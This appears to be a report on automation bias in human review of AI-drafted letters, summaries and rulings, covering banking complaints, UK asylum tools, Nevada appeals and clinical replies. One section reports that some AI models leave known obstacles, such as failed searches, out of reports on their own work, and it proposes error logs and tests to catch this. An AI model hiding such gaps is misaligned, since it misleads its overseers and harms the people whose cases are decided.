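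C4TBH's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* tested Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT along with three smaller models. It reports that correcting a draft could take a doctor longer than writing a reply from scratch. Similarity to a doctor's reply is an imperfect measure of quality, because a doctor who knows the patient may answer in one line when a longer answer could be equally correct.

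The missing questions are the most relevant finding for a complaints desk. When the file is incomplete, the best reply is sometimes a question, such as "When did you speak to us, and do you remember who you spoke to?" A tool set up to draft final responses may write a confident rejection instead. An analyst who checks the wording of that rejection may not consider whether the bank should send a final response yet.

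### When the tool doesn't report what it couldn't find

A model's report on its own work can also leave out an obstacle it met, such as a missing file. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two new models, which in two tests left out such obstacles more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behavior, which the company calls "blocker deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives the system card's finding as both models being "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

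The word "known" distinguishes this problem from the widow's misfiled phone note, which her bank's search never retrieved, so the model had no error message to pass on. If the tool instead requests the call records and the system times out, the model has direct evidence that the file is incomplete. If it then drafts a rejection without mentioning the failed request, the analyst sees the same screen she would see after a successful search.

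Consider the sentence "We have found no record of an agreement to stop the charges." It could appear in a draft for three different reasons:

| What happened | Is the sentence true? | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| The search covered all the records, and there is no note | Yes | Ask the employee before rejecting her account |
| The search ran but missed a note in the husband's records | Yes, but misleading | Search the linked records |
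| The request for call records timed out | Yes, but the bank hasn't looked | Run the search again before replying |

The analyst can't tell these apart by reading the sentence. Links to the retrieved documents wouldn't help either, because the useful document is missing in every row. She needs a record of which searches ran, which systems they covered and which ones failed.

Ordinary software should produce that record. When a request for a file fails, the system connecting the model to the bank's records receives an error code. It can then display "call records: not searched" beside the draft, whether or not the model mentions the failure, and block approval until someone has tried again. This catches the timeout, but the bank still needs the missing-document trigger to catch the misfiled note.

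OpenAI reports that instructions also substantially reduce the omissions in Codex, its coding agent. A bank would have to write its own instructions and test them on complaints, since a prompt that works for programming tasks may not work for letters. It could take 100 closed cases, make one important file unavailable in each, and count how many drafts disclose the problem. Even if all 100 did, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. The bank should repeat the test whenever it changes models, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did worse at this than the model before them.

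OpenAI's tests of what models report don't measure what reviewers notice. No published experiment appears to measure how often people spot an undisclosed gap in an AI-written draft. People probably rarely spot such a gap when the draft contains no hint of it.

### Which errors reviewers catch

Research on language models often groups these faults together as "hallucinations". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the material the model received, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. A draft can have one without the other. If the bank's search retrieves last year's policy, the tool can copy it faithfully and give the widow an outdated answer. An analyst who checks the draft against the retrieved policy will then wrongly confirm the answer.

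Cossio counts omitting crucial details as a way of contradicting the source. This makes sense for someone scoring a model with the source in hand, but it is better for a reviewer to treat omissions separately, because finding them takes a different kind of check.

| Kind of error | Example from the widow's case | What the analyst must do to find it | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or wrong fact | "You agreed to these charges in May" | Compare the statement with the record | Mixed: 82% of wrong digits and similar slips caught in the emissions task, but at most 35% of doctors caught the typo |
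| Omission | No mention of the death, the promise or the solicitor | Read the whole letter and, for some facts, the file | Usually missed: five of 20 doctors flagged the diabetic emergency |
| Changed emphasis | "Customer is unhappy about charges" | Read the original and compare the overall impression | Summaries changed readers' choices; no catch rate |
| Undisclosed gap | "We have found no record", after a failed search | Check which searches ran | No catch rate |

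There is good evidence that reviewers catch errors only when a detail is wrong, the correct one is close at hand, and they are asked directly whether the detail is right. Even then, they miss nearly one in five of these errors.

These differences can distort a bank's own records. Suppose the tool produces 20 drafts with a wrong sum and 20 that omit something important. If analysts catch 80% of the wrong sums and 25% of the omissions, the correction log will contain 16 wrong sums and five omissions. A manager reading the log will conclude that wrong sums are about three times as common and ask the supplier to fix those first. But only four letters with a wrong sum reached customers, compared with 15 that omitted something important. To find those 15, someone has to check the approved drafts against the original letters and files.

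## Which remedies for automation bias work in trials

A remedy for automation bias should reduce the number of wrong drafts that analysts approve, without leading them to reject or worsen too many good ones. A trial that measures only one of these effects can make a remedy look better than it is. For example, an analyst who rejects every draft approves no wrong ones, but the bank then gets no benefit from the tool.

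Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many of the studies that found automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work like their own. A remedy may therefore succeed with online workers partly because they weren't trying very hard to begin with. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) also points out that researchers have tested most remedies on choices between right and wrong answers, and less often on AI-assisted writing. None of the trials below included complaint handlers.

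### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers think before they see or accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). At the bank, the analyst would read the customer's letter, record "pay", "reject" or "need more information", and only then see the tool's recommendation and draft.

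Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people had to answer before they saw the suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. The table combines these three versions because their results did not differ significantly.

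| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did far worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must also have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Working back from the averages, the gain was 19 percentage points and the loss was about five.

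That tradeoff gets worse as the tool gets better. Suppose the same rough differences applied to 1,000 draft letters, 50 of them wrong. Having analysts decide first would correct about ten of the wrong letters but introduce errors into nearly 50 good ones. The bank can avoid most of those new errors by sending disagreements to a colleague instead of automatically using the analyst's first answer.

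Staff surveys would be a poor way to choose a design, because people tended to do worse on the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the system more. Cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, raising their share of completely correct answers on the AI's mistakes from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

People may also abandon a correct first judgment after seeing the AI's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rate each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last case, a supposed AI system's assessment contradicted the evidence. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66% gave the right rating. After they saw it and could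 change their rating, 43% were right. In the group that saw the assessment first, 34% were right at the same stage, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no lasting benefit from judging first.

Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong assessment. Another 67 chose "medium", halfway between the AI's assessment and what the evidence supported. An analyst who has decided that the widow deserves her £340 might compromise in the same way after seeing a draft rejection, and offer £100 as a goodwill gesture. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a person judge first, with the AI as a second opinion and a third party to settle any disagreement.

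The most recent trial is the least encouraging. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a randomised study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six said unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

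One group formed its own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve its performance, and in the final block it scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the AI first. This is surprising because independent judgment should help most when the AI is always wrong. The researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in that block, which may explain the result. A doctor misled by the mismatch could have recorded a wrong answer, seen the AI give the same answer, and become more confident.

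The trial tested only one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. With 48 people split between two groups, part of the 13-point gap may be due to chance. The researchers call their evidence initial. Still, the participants were doctors working on a medical task, so they resemble the bank's analysts more than people choosing ingredients online do.

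Deciding first can work only if the analyst bases her first view on good evidence. If she reads only the tool's summary of the widow's letter before recording "reject", her view still depends on the tool. She has to read the original, which would take about 45 hours a week across the letters without a legal-threat flag. Recording a view adds roughly four hours at 15 seconds a letter. If that is too much, the bank could require it only when the tool recommends rejection, since mistaken rejections deny customers money.

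### Explaining the recommendation

An explanation is meant to show the analyst how the tool reached its answer and help them spot faulty reasoning. Whether it does this seems to depend on the kind of fault.

In February 2025 the FCA published a test of this, *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). The study showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications and the decisions an algorithm had helped to make. The participants, who were consumers rather than bank staff, imagined themselves as the applicant, accepted or challenged each decision, and earned money for correct answers.

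Three of the five decisions were wrongful rejections. In one, the algorithm used a debt-collection record when the applicant had none. In another, it relied on a single fact and left out the applicant's £180,000 income and low use of credit. In the third, it left out relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

People saw one of four explanations. A data list showed everything available to the algorithm, including facts it hadn't used. A factor list showed only the facts it had used and how important each was. A third combined parts of both, and a fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the approximate share of people who correctly challenged each rejection.

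| Error | Data list | Factor list | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Relied on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Left out relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

More detailed explanations of the algorithm's reasoning helped people slightly when the data were wrong, but did considerable harm when the reasoning was wrong. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra information may hide the error, or may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule was sensible. People given more detailed explanations were also more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, although they were worse at it.

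The bottom row of the table is closest to the widow's case. A factor list omits whatever the algorithm didn't use, much as the tool's summary omits the employee's promise. An explanation of her draft rejection would cite the right clause and apply it correctly, which would make the decision look more solid.

The experiment can't show that explanations are worse than nothing, because everyone received one. Analysts also know the bank's policies and may be better than consumers at challenging its reasoning. But the result is consistent with other research. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* concludes from earlier studies that explanations alone do not reduce overreliance. They may be more useful when the AI is right. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with members of the public, written reasoning reduced the mistakes people made when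 the AI's suggestion was correct, while highlighting had no notable effect.

A 100-word explanation takes about 25 seconds to read, which adds up to six and a half hours a week across the roughly 930 letters. The bank may still want explanations, since an analyst can hardly defend a decision without knowing the reason for it. If so, it should show the facts the tool did not use alongside those it used.

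### Links from each claim to its source

Source links let the analyst click a sentence in the summary and see the passage it came from, which makes wrong facts quicker to find. If each summary contains four statements and each statement takes ten seconds to check, checking them all takes 40 seconds per summary, or about ten hours a week in total.

The evidence for providing sources is mildly positive. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises an earlier finding that explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources made people more likely to rely on correct suggestions and less likely to accept incorrect ones. This benefit depends on people using the sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) warns that people may treat the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility, and cites a study of AI search in which participants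 rarely clicked them.

The length of the linked passage also matters. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people rated the passages that different systems offered to support AI answers. Long passages were hard to interpret even when they contained nothing unnecessary, and one participant asked for highlighting that matched each sentence to a part of the answer. Very short passages could leave out needed context. For example, an extract from a police report didn't make clear whether the named officer had used force. The study measured how useful people found the passages but didn't measure how many errors people caught.

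Links from the summary to the source can't reveal an omission. Every statement in the summary of the widow's letter is true, so every link would lead to text that supports it. The bank could also highlight each sentence in her letter that the summary does not cover, which would mark her husband's death, the promise and the solicitor on page two. *PaperTrail* (2026) does this for scientific papers, with an interface that marks both unsupported claims in the AI's answer and claims in the paper that the answer omits. Highlighting would still miss the phone note, because the search never found it.

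### Showing the evidence without a recommendation

The bank could withhold the tool's recommendation altogether, so that the analyst couldn't rely on it. The analyst would see the customer's letter, the account history, the call log and the relevant terms, and choose an outcome. The tool would then draft a letter to match, which would still save much of the typing.

Withholding the AI's suggestions also deprives people of good advice. In the meal experiment, people without AI did much better than the others when the AI would have been wrong, but across all meals they were 14 points less accurate than people with suggestions. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, hiding the AI's estimate lowered accuracy when people had to judge every statement, but not when they judged only those on which the AI was unsure.

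Withholding therefore makes most sense for letters where the tool's confidence is low or the missing-document trigger has fired. If that covers 100 letters a week and each takes ten extra minutes, withholding adds about 17 hours of work a week.

Neither experiment tested a screen of evidence selected by an AI, and that selection can steer the analyst just as a recommendation does. If the screen shows the overdraft terms but not the phone note, the widow's complaint looks weak even without a recommendation. The analyst therefore needs to be able to search the records herself.

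### Warnings and training

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested an inexpensive remedy, a short lesson on how AI goes wrong, on 36 Estonian high school students. About half read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The others read only a general introduction. Everyone then attempted eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, four of which were wrong.

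Students who read the lesson accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19%, which was a statistically significant difference. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious in general without helping them tell good answers from bad. But it took only three or four minutes longer to read than the introduction, and 36 students are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

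Other results are mixed. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced over-reliance; in one, the text warned people that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how school students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But in *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), Peters and Scharlau told some participants in an image-classification task to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. According to their research centre, TRR 318, this did not improve performance and tended to make it worse.

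Longer training doesn't remove automation bias either. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had 20 hours of training and still scored 14 points lower when some of the AI's advice was wrong.

Warnings about a particular case look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put serious errors in three of the recommendations. They randomly assigned some doctors to see only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

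Doctors who were warned with a benchmark figure and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the figure and the ratings together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Unlike a general warning, which applies equally to every case, the ratings can help doctors decide which cases need more of their time.

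Glancing at a traffic light takes the analyst almost no time, though the bank has to pay for three more models. The danger is that the light shows green when the draft is wrong. If all three models are given the same incomplete file, they will probably all recommend rejecting the widow's complaint, and the analyst will have less reason to look further. The checking models should receive the original letter and the call log, and the light should never show green when a search has failed or a document is missing.

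### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the organisation puts in the review queue to see whether anyone catches it. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags the bag, she sees a message that the threat was artificial, and if she lets it through, she sees a message that she missed it. Her employer can then measure the detection rate without waiting for real threats.

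That rate applies to projected threats and is a less reliable guide to real ones, which may look different. Nobody knows how many real threats there are, because screeners don't record the weapons they miss. This also makes it hard to establish how much the practice improves detection of real threats.

Axon, an American maker of police body cameras, offers a text version in Draft One, its software that writes police reports from body-camera audio. Departments can switch on an optional setting that inserts obvious errors into the draft, which the officer must remove before filing the report. This tests whether the officer read the draft, but not whether he compared it with the recording. An analyst could likewise delete a stray sentence about a fishing licence from the widow's rejection letter without checking whether the rejection was right.

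The errors a bank plants to test its analysts should therefore resemble the mistakes its tool makes. Some drafts should contain a wrong sum, and others should fail to mention a bereavement or a solicitor. Some should come with a file from which the bank has removed an important document, and the analyst passes by asking where it is. Closed complaints that the bank later had to correct are a good source of these errors.

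Suppose the bank seeds 20 of these a week among the 930 or so letters. At seven and a half minutes each, they take two and a half hours of analysts' time, plus the time to prepare them. If analysts catch 75%, the margin of error after ten weeks is about six percentage points. The desk needs roughly three analysts if each reviews 60 letters a day. The margin for each analyst is then about ten points, which is too wide to rank them fairly. The results are more useful for comparing types of error, though that also takes time.

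The software must block any seeded letter from reaching a customer, even if the analyst approves it. Once she has decided, it should show her the planted mistake and give her the genuine draft to review. Analysts may feel tricked, so the bank should tell them that the programme exists and promise not to discipline anyone for a single miss. They may also learn to recognise seeds that look artificial, in which case the catch rate will rise while real errors still get through.

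Neely recommends that any executive who relies on human oversight seed the review queue with deliberately faulty drafts and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. The reason to seed is to measure how often analysts catch errors. Analysts may still stop expecting errors, because seeding leaves them rare. If 2% of real drafts are wrong, 20 seeds a week raise the share of faulty drafts to only about 4%.

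### A second reader who hasn't seen the first answer

A second reader helps only if she can find what the first one missed. If two analysts each independently miss 30% of wrong sums, and either can stop the letter, only 9% get past both. But if each misses 75% of omissions, 56% still get through. The two will also tend to miss the same errors if both read the same summary, or if the second can see that the first has approved the draft.

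For the second reading to be independent, the analyst should receive the original letter and the full file, without the tool's recommendation, its summary or her colleague's decision. That roughly doubles the human work, so the bank might reserve it for rejections that would be hard to reverse. When she and her colleague disagree, somebody else should decide, as Agudo and colleagues suggest. Asking them to compromise would bring back the problem of the £100 goodwill payment.

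It takes less staff time to have other analysts decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the first decision. The bank could do this with 50 approved letters each week, which would take a little over eight hours at ten minutes each. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) similarly proposes that experts spot-check medical AI or audit random samples of its work over time. This is a recommendation, not a trial result.

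Re-deciding a sample of cases usually can't stop a bad letter, because the bank has already sent it, but it can lead to an apology and a refund. Combined with seeding, it can also show how often the tool is wrong. Suppose re-decisions show that 2% of all drafts went out wrong, and seeding shows that analysts catch 60% of errors. Analysts then miss 40% of errors, so about 5% of the tool's drafts must be wrong. This estimate works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to catch as the real ones.

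Two good complaint handlers can reasonably differ over £50 for inconvenience, so disagreement doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. The bank should therefore have pairs of analysts decide some cases without the tool, to see how often they disagree anyway.

### More time and an easier way to say no

Lowering reviewers' daily caseload would give them more time to read each case, but the evidence that this reduces automation bias is indirect. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, specialists gave more weight to the AI's estimate when they were short of time, but no trial cited here varied daily caseload.

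Extra time helps less if people use it to doubt correct answers as well as wrong ones. Puppart and Aru found that students who took longer over ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them, and the same was true of its correct answers. These are correlations, and the students may have been slower when they were confused. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment is better evidence because Buçinca and colleagues assigned it at random. It worked about as well as the other forms of cognitive forcing.

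An analyst who reviews 60 letters in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each. Cutting the target to 40 would give her just over 11 minutes, but the bank would need between one and two more analysts to handle the same 930 letters. The money spent on them would be wasted if she still approved the widow's rejection after 40 seconds. A lower target should come with a requirement to open the original letter, and with seeded errors to check whether the extra time makes a difference.

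Changing the screen is much cheaper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that how strong automation bias is and how long it persists appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, requiring people to type a correction made them reject fewer figures. The bank could give the analyst a "something is wrong" button that is beside "approve", is the same size and needs only one click. Clicking it would send the letter to a colleague or back for more searching, and whoever fixed the letter would record the reason.

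Some analysts might use the button to get rid of difficult letters. The bank can monitor this by checking how many returned letters had a fault, and by asking for a short written reason on a random sample of both approvals and rejections. It shouldn't set a target for either button, since analysts would soon learn to meet it.

### The remedies compared

An asterisk marks a remedy that experts, regulators or suppliers often recommend but that none of these trials tested on case-handling staff. The costs are estimates for the invented bank.

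| Remedy | Strength of evidence | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first* | Mixed: helped in the meal experiment, no lasting benefit in Agudo and colleagues' experiments, no benefit with heart sounds | About 49 hours a week for every letter | People abandon a good first view, or form a bad one from poor evidence |
| Explanations* | One large experiment, on consumers; harmful for some errors | About 6.5 hours a week | People check that the tool followed its rule and miss what it left out |
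| Links to sources* | Limited but mildly positive | About 10 hours a week if analysts use them | People don't click; links from a summary can't reveal omissions |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Indirect | About 17 hours a week for 100 letters | Loses good advice; the choice of evidence can mislead |
| General warnings and training* | Mixed; the short lesson was tested on only 36 students | Minutes to days per person | People reject more correct advice |
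| Case-specific warnings | One promising trial with 72 doctors | Seconds per letter, plus three models | A false green light |
| Seeded errors* | Useful for measurement; effect on real errors uncertain | About 2.5 hours a week, plus preparation | Obvious seeds test only whether someone read the draft |
| Second independent reader* | Indirect | Roughly double the human work | Both readers miss the same thing |
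| Blind re-decision of a sample* | Useful for measurement; no trial | About 8 hours a week for 50 letters | Finds errors after the letter has gone |
| Lower caseload* | Indirect | One or two more analysts | Extra time may not go into checking |
| Rejection as easy as approval | Indirect, from one large experiment | Small change to the screen | Analysts may pass on difficult letters |

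## What happens in systems already in use

Unlike experimenters, organisations that use AI on real cases seldom know which drafts were wrong, so they tend to report what is easy to count, such as minutes saved. The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has published more than most.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

The transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more, and the official who decides the claim has to know what is in it. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense the transcript into a short document. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. Neither tool recommends an outcome, so they do less than the invented bank's drafting tool.

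The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools. Each pilot took place in two decision-making units, which the department chose because they were available.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
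| Officials without it | 15 each time | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes reviewing the transcript | 37 minutes researching country policy |

The 23-minute saving is 32%, so reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Officials logged these times themselves. Reviews may have been faster because the summary helped officials find their way around the transcript or because they read less of it, and the logged times don't distinguish between the two.

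In the pilot, technical specialists read every case summary before any official saw it. They judged 9% inaccurate or incomplete and removed them, and those cases went ahead without a summary. This protected the applicants, but officials saw only summaries that had passed the check, so the pilot produced no evidence on whether they would have noticed the problems in the 9% that were removed.

The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some officials said the summaries saved them very little time as a result. Only 26 people responded to a survey about the summaries. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but just 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Another 23%, about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries, and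 this percentage has since appeared in a minister's answer to Parliament and a campaign briefing.

The department checked the quality of decisions by reviewing a dip-sample, a small selection of finished cases, with its quality assurance tool, Calibre. A similar share of decisions passed with and without the summaries, and reviewers attributed none of the failures to the summary tool. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size, and a small sample can miss a large difference. If 90% of 50 decisions had passed in each group, for example, the true rates could still have differed by about 12 percentage points. It is also hard to tell whether the summary tool contributed to a failure. If a summary omits a threat that the applicant described and the official overlooks it, the reviewer will probably record that the official failed to consider the evidence.

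### Why staff can't rule out their own bias

The Home Office also interviewed 11 officials who had used the summaries. None felt that a summary had influenced their decisions or could do so, since the summaries didn't replace any stage of the process. Ten interviews about the search tool gave a similar impression.

Interviews can reveal reliance that people are aware of. If several officials had admitted to deciding from the summary alone, the department would have had strong evidence of a problem. A denial is much weaker evidence that there is no problem, because someone who misses a fact the summary left out doesn't notice, and remembers only reading a clear account and reaching a reasonable decision. In the simulated patient-reply study, 90% of the doctors said they trusted an AI whose errors they had mostly missed.

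Officials also had a reason to deny it, since admitting that they had relied on a summary could sound like admitting that they hadn't considered all the evidence. Even if all 11 people were right about themselves, the sample is so small that nearly a quarter of all users could still have felt influenced.

A better test would compare officials' decisions rather than ask them about their own thinking. Using closed cases, the department could give every official the full transcript and a summary, but leave one important fact out of the summary for half of them. If the two groups decided differently, the summary must have influenced their decisions.

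### Rollout and the legal challenge

The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout. The search tool went into full use in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London. Both tools use GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

In March 2026, Open Rights Group published an 84-page legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises their reasoning. They point out that, unlike a search index, which only links to existing documents, both tools write new text that may "filter out" crucial information. An official who relies on this text may fail to consider relevant evidence or base the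 decision on a factual mistake, and either could make the decision unlawful. They also argue that the Home Office may have a duty to investigate the tools' accuracy and possible bias before using them on real claims.

The barristers conclude that applicants have a right to know that AI is involved and to see the summary of their own interview. Their legal argument was written for a client that opposes the tools, and a court might disagree. But showing applicants the summary is a sensible safeguard against omissions, because an applicant knows what she said and can spot a gap without reading 50 pages. The invented bank could likewise send the widow its summary of her complaint and ask whether anything is missing. She would immediately notice that it omits her husband's death and the promise.

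In its answers, the government relies mainly on officials to catch errors in the summaries. On 20 April 2026, Alex Norris, the responsible minister, cited the pilot figures when an MP asked about error rates, and said the summary tool was not yet in operation (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). It went live a week later. When asked in another question how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris replied that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that regular quality checks test whether they considered every document. The department was also planning a way for staff to report errors, like the inbox it had created for the search tool.

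In the pilot, a specialist checked each summary first, but that answer doesn't mention such a check. If 9% of summaries are still faulty, officials may now be the only people who can catch them. Alsherif and Deen object that officials don't have to check the AI's text against the source. The duty to read everything only partly answers this objection, because an official can read the transcript and then write the decision from the summary days later.

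The duty is also hard to reconcile with a saving of 23 minutes, unless officials save the time by not rereading a transcript they already know. The evaluation provides some support for this explanation, since users described the summary as a refresher.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The Home Office says it has completed equality assessments for both tools. Alsherif and Deen report that it has not published them, has refused to disclose the summary tool's prompt, and has not listed either tool in the government's public register of algorithms. DWP, by contrast, has published recall and precision for its journal tool. The briefing calls for the Home Office to suspend both tools and for the immigration inspectorate to investigate.

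### Nevada's draft rulings

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the state's employment agency was about to introduce a $2.6 million Google tool that reviews the hearing record and the law, then drafts the ruling. The referee must approve the draft.

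The tool takes about 5 minutes, and the agency expects human review to add 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The tool and review together could therefore save hours on a complicated appeal but take longer than a referee working alone on a simple one.

Google's contract requires the tool to produce decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. At that rate, a referee with 100 appeals would have ten wrong drafts to catch. The rate could overstate the tool's accuracy, because workers who read the AI's ruling before forming their own view may accept some wrong ones. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents. The agency has fixed both problems, according to its director, Christopher Sewell.

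The agency had been less cautious a few months earlier, in its entry for a technology award. *Transforming Public Service* (Nevada DETR, 2025) listed a reduction of up to 75% in decision time and "significantly improved" consistency. The entry predates the rollout, so these results presumably came from testing.

The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, predicts that review will become a formality, because a referee who often rejects drafts will slow down a process that the agency designed for speed. The worry is reasonable, but a referee who held the hearing has listened to the witnesses and probably formed a view before the draft appears, advantages that the bank's analyst lacks. Figures on how often referees change the outcome, and in whose favour, would show whether these advantages help.

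### When rejecting takes more work

The Home Office's "Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases" (IPIC) tool applies fixed rules to migrants' records and recommends which immigration action an official should consider next. The official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about the tool. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

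The first rule is more worrying because, in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer figures when each rejection required extra work. The second rule is harder to interpret. It gives officials more time to change a rejection to an acceptance, but less time to undo their acceptance of a bad recommendation.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's account of how staff use IPIC. The department says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptance or rejection. It says accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because staff must still enter it in another system. It also says that IPIC only prioritises cases and never recommends granting or refusing an application or bail. The ICO accepted this description, but it was deciding what information the department had to disclose and did not test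 how carefully officials review the recommendations.

Even without targets, officials have an incentive to accept a recommendation, because doing so saves the time it would take to explain a rejection. The Home Office checks a random sample of IPIC's data or rules each year. This could reveal a bad rule, but it wouldn't show how often officials accept a bad recommendation.

In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). According to Computer Weekly, the second tool recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag.

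### What clinicians do with drafts

Hospitals have some of the most detailed records of how people use AI-written replies, because their software logs when someone opens a message, starts a reply and sends it. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. For each reply, the clinician could start from GPT-4's draft or a blank page.

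Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases but often deleted nearly all of it. Only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, kept more than about a tenth of the draft's wording. The tool's usage rate could therefore be accurately reported as 58% or 25%, depending on what counts as use. Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and gastroenterologists 30%, although the hospital used the same prompts for both.

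Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft took a median of 153 seconds per message, compared with 157 for those who started from a blank page. They spent less time writing but more time reading before they began. More reading may be good for a reviewer. The study measured time and similarity, but not whether the replies were correct.

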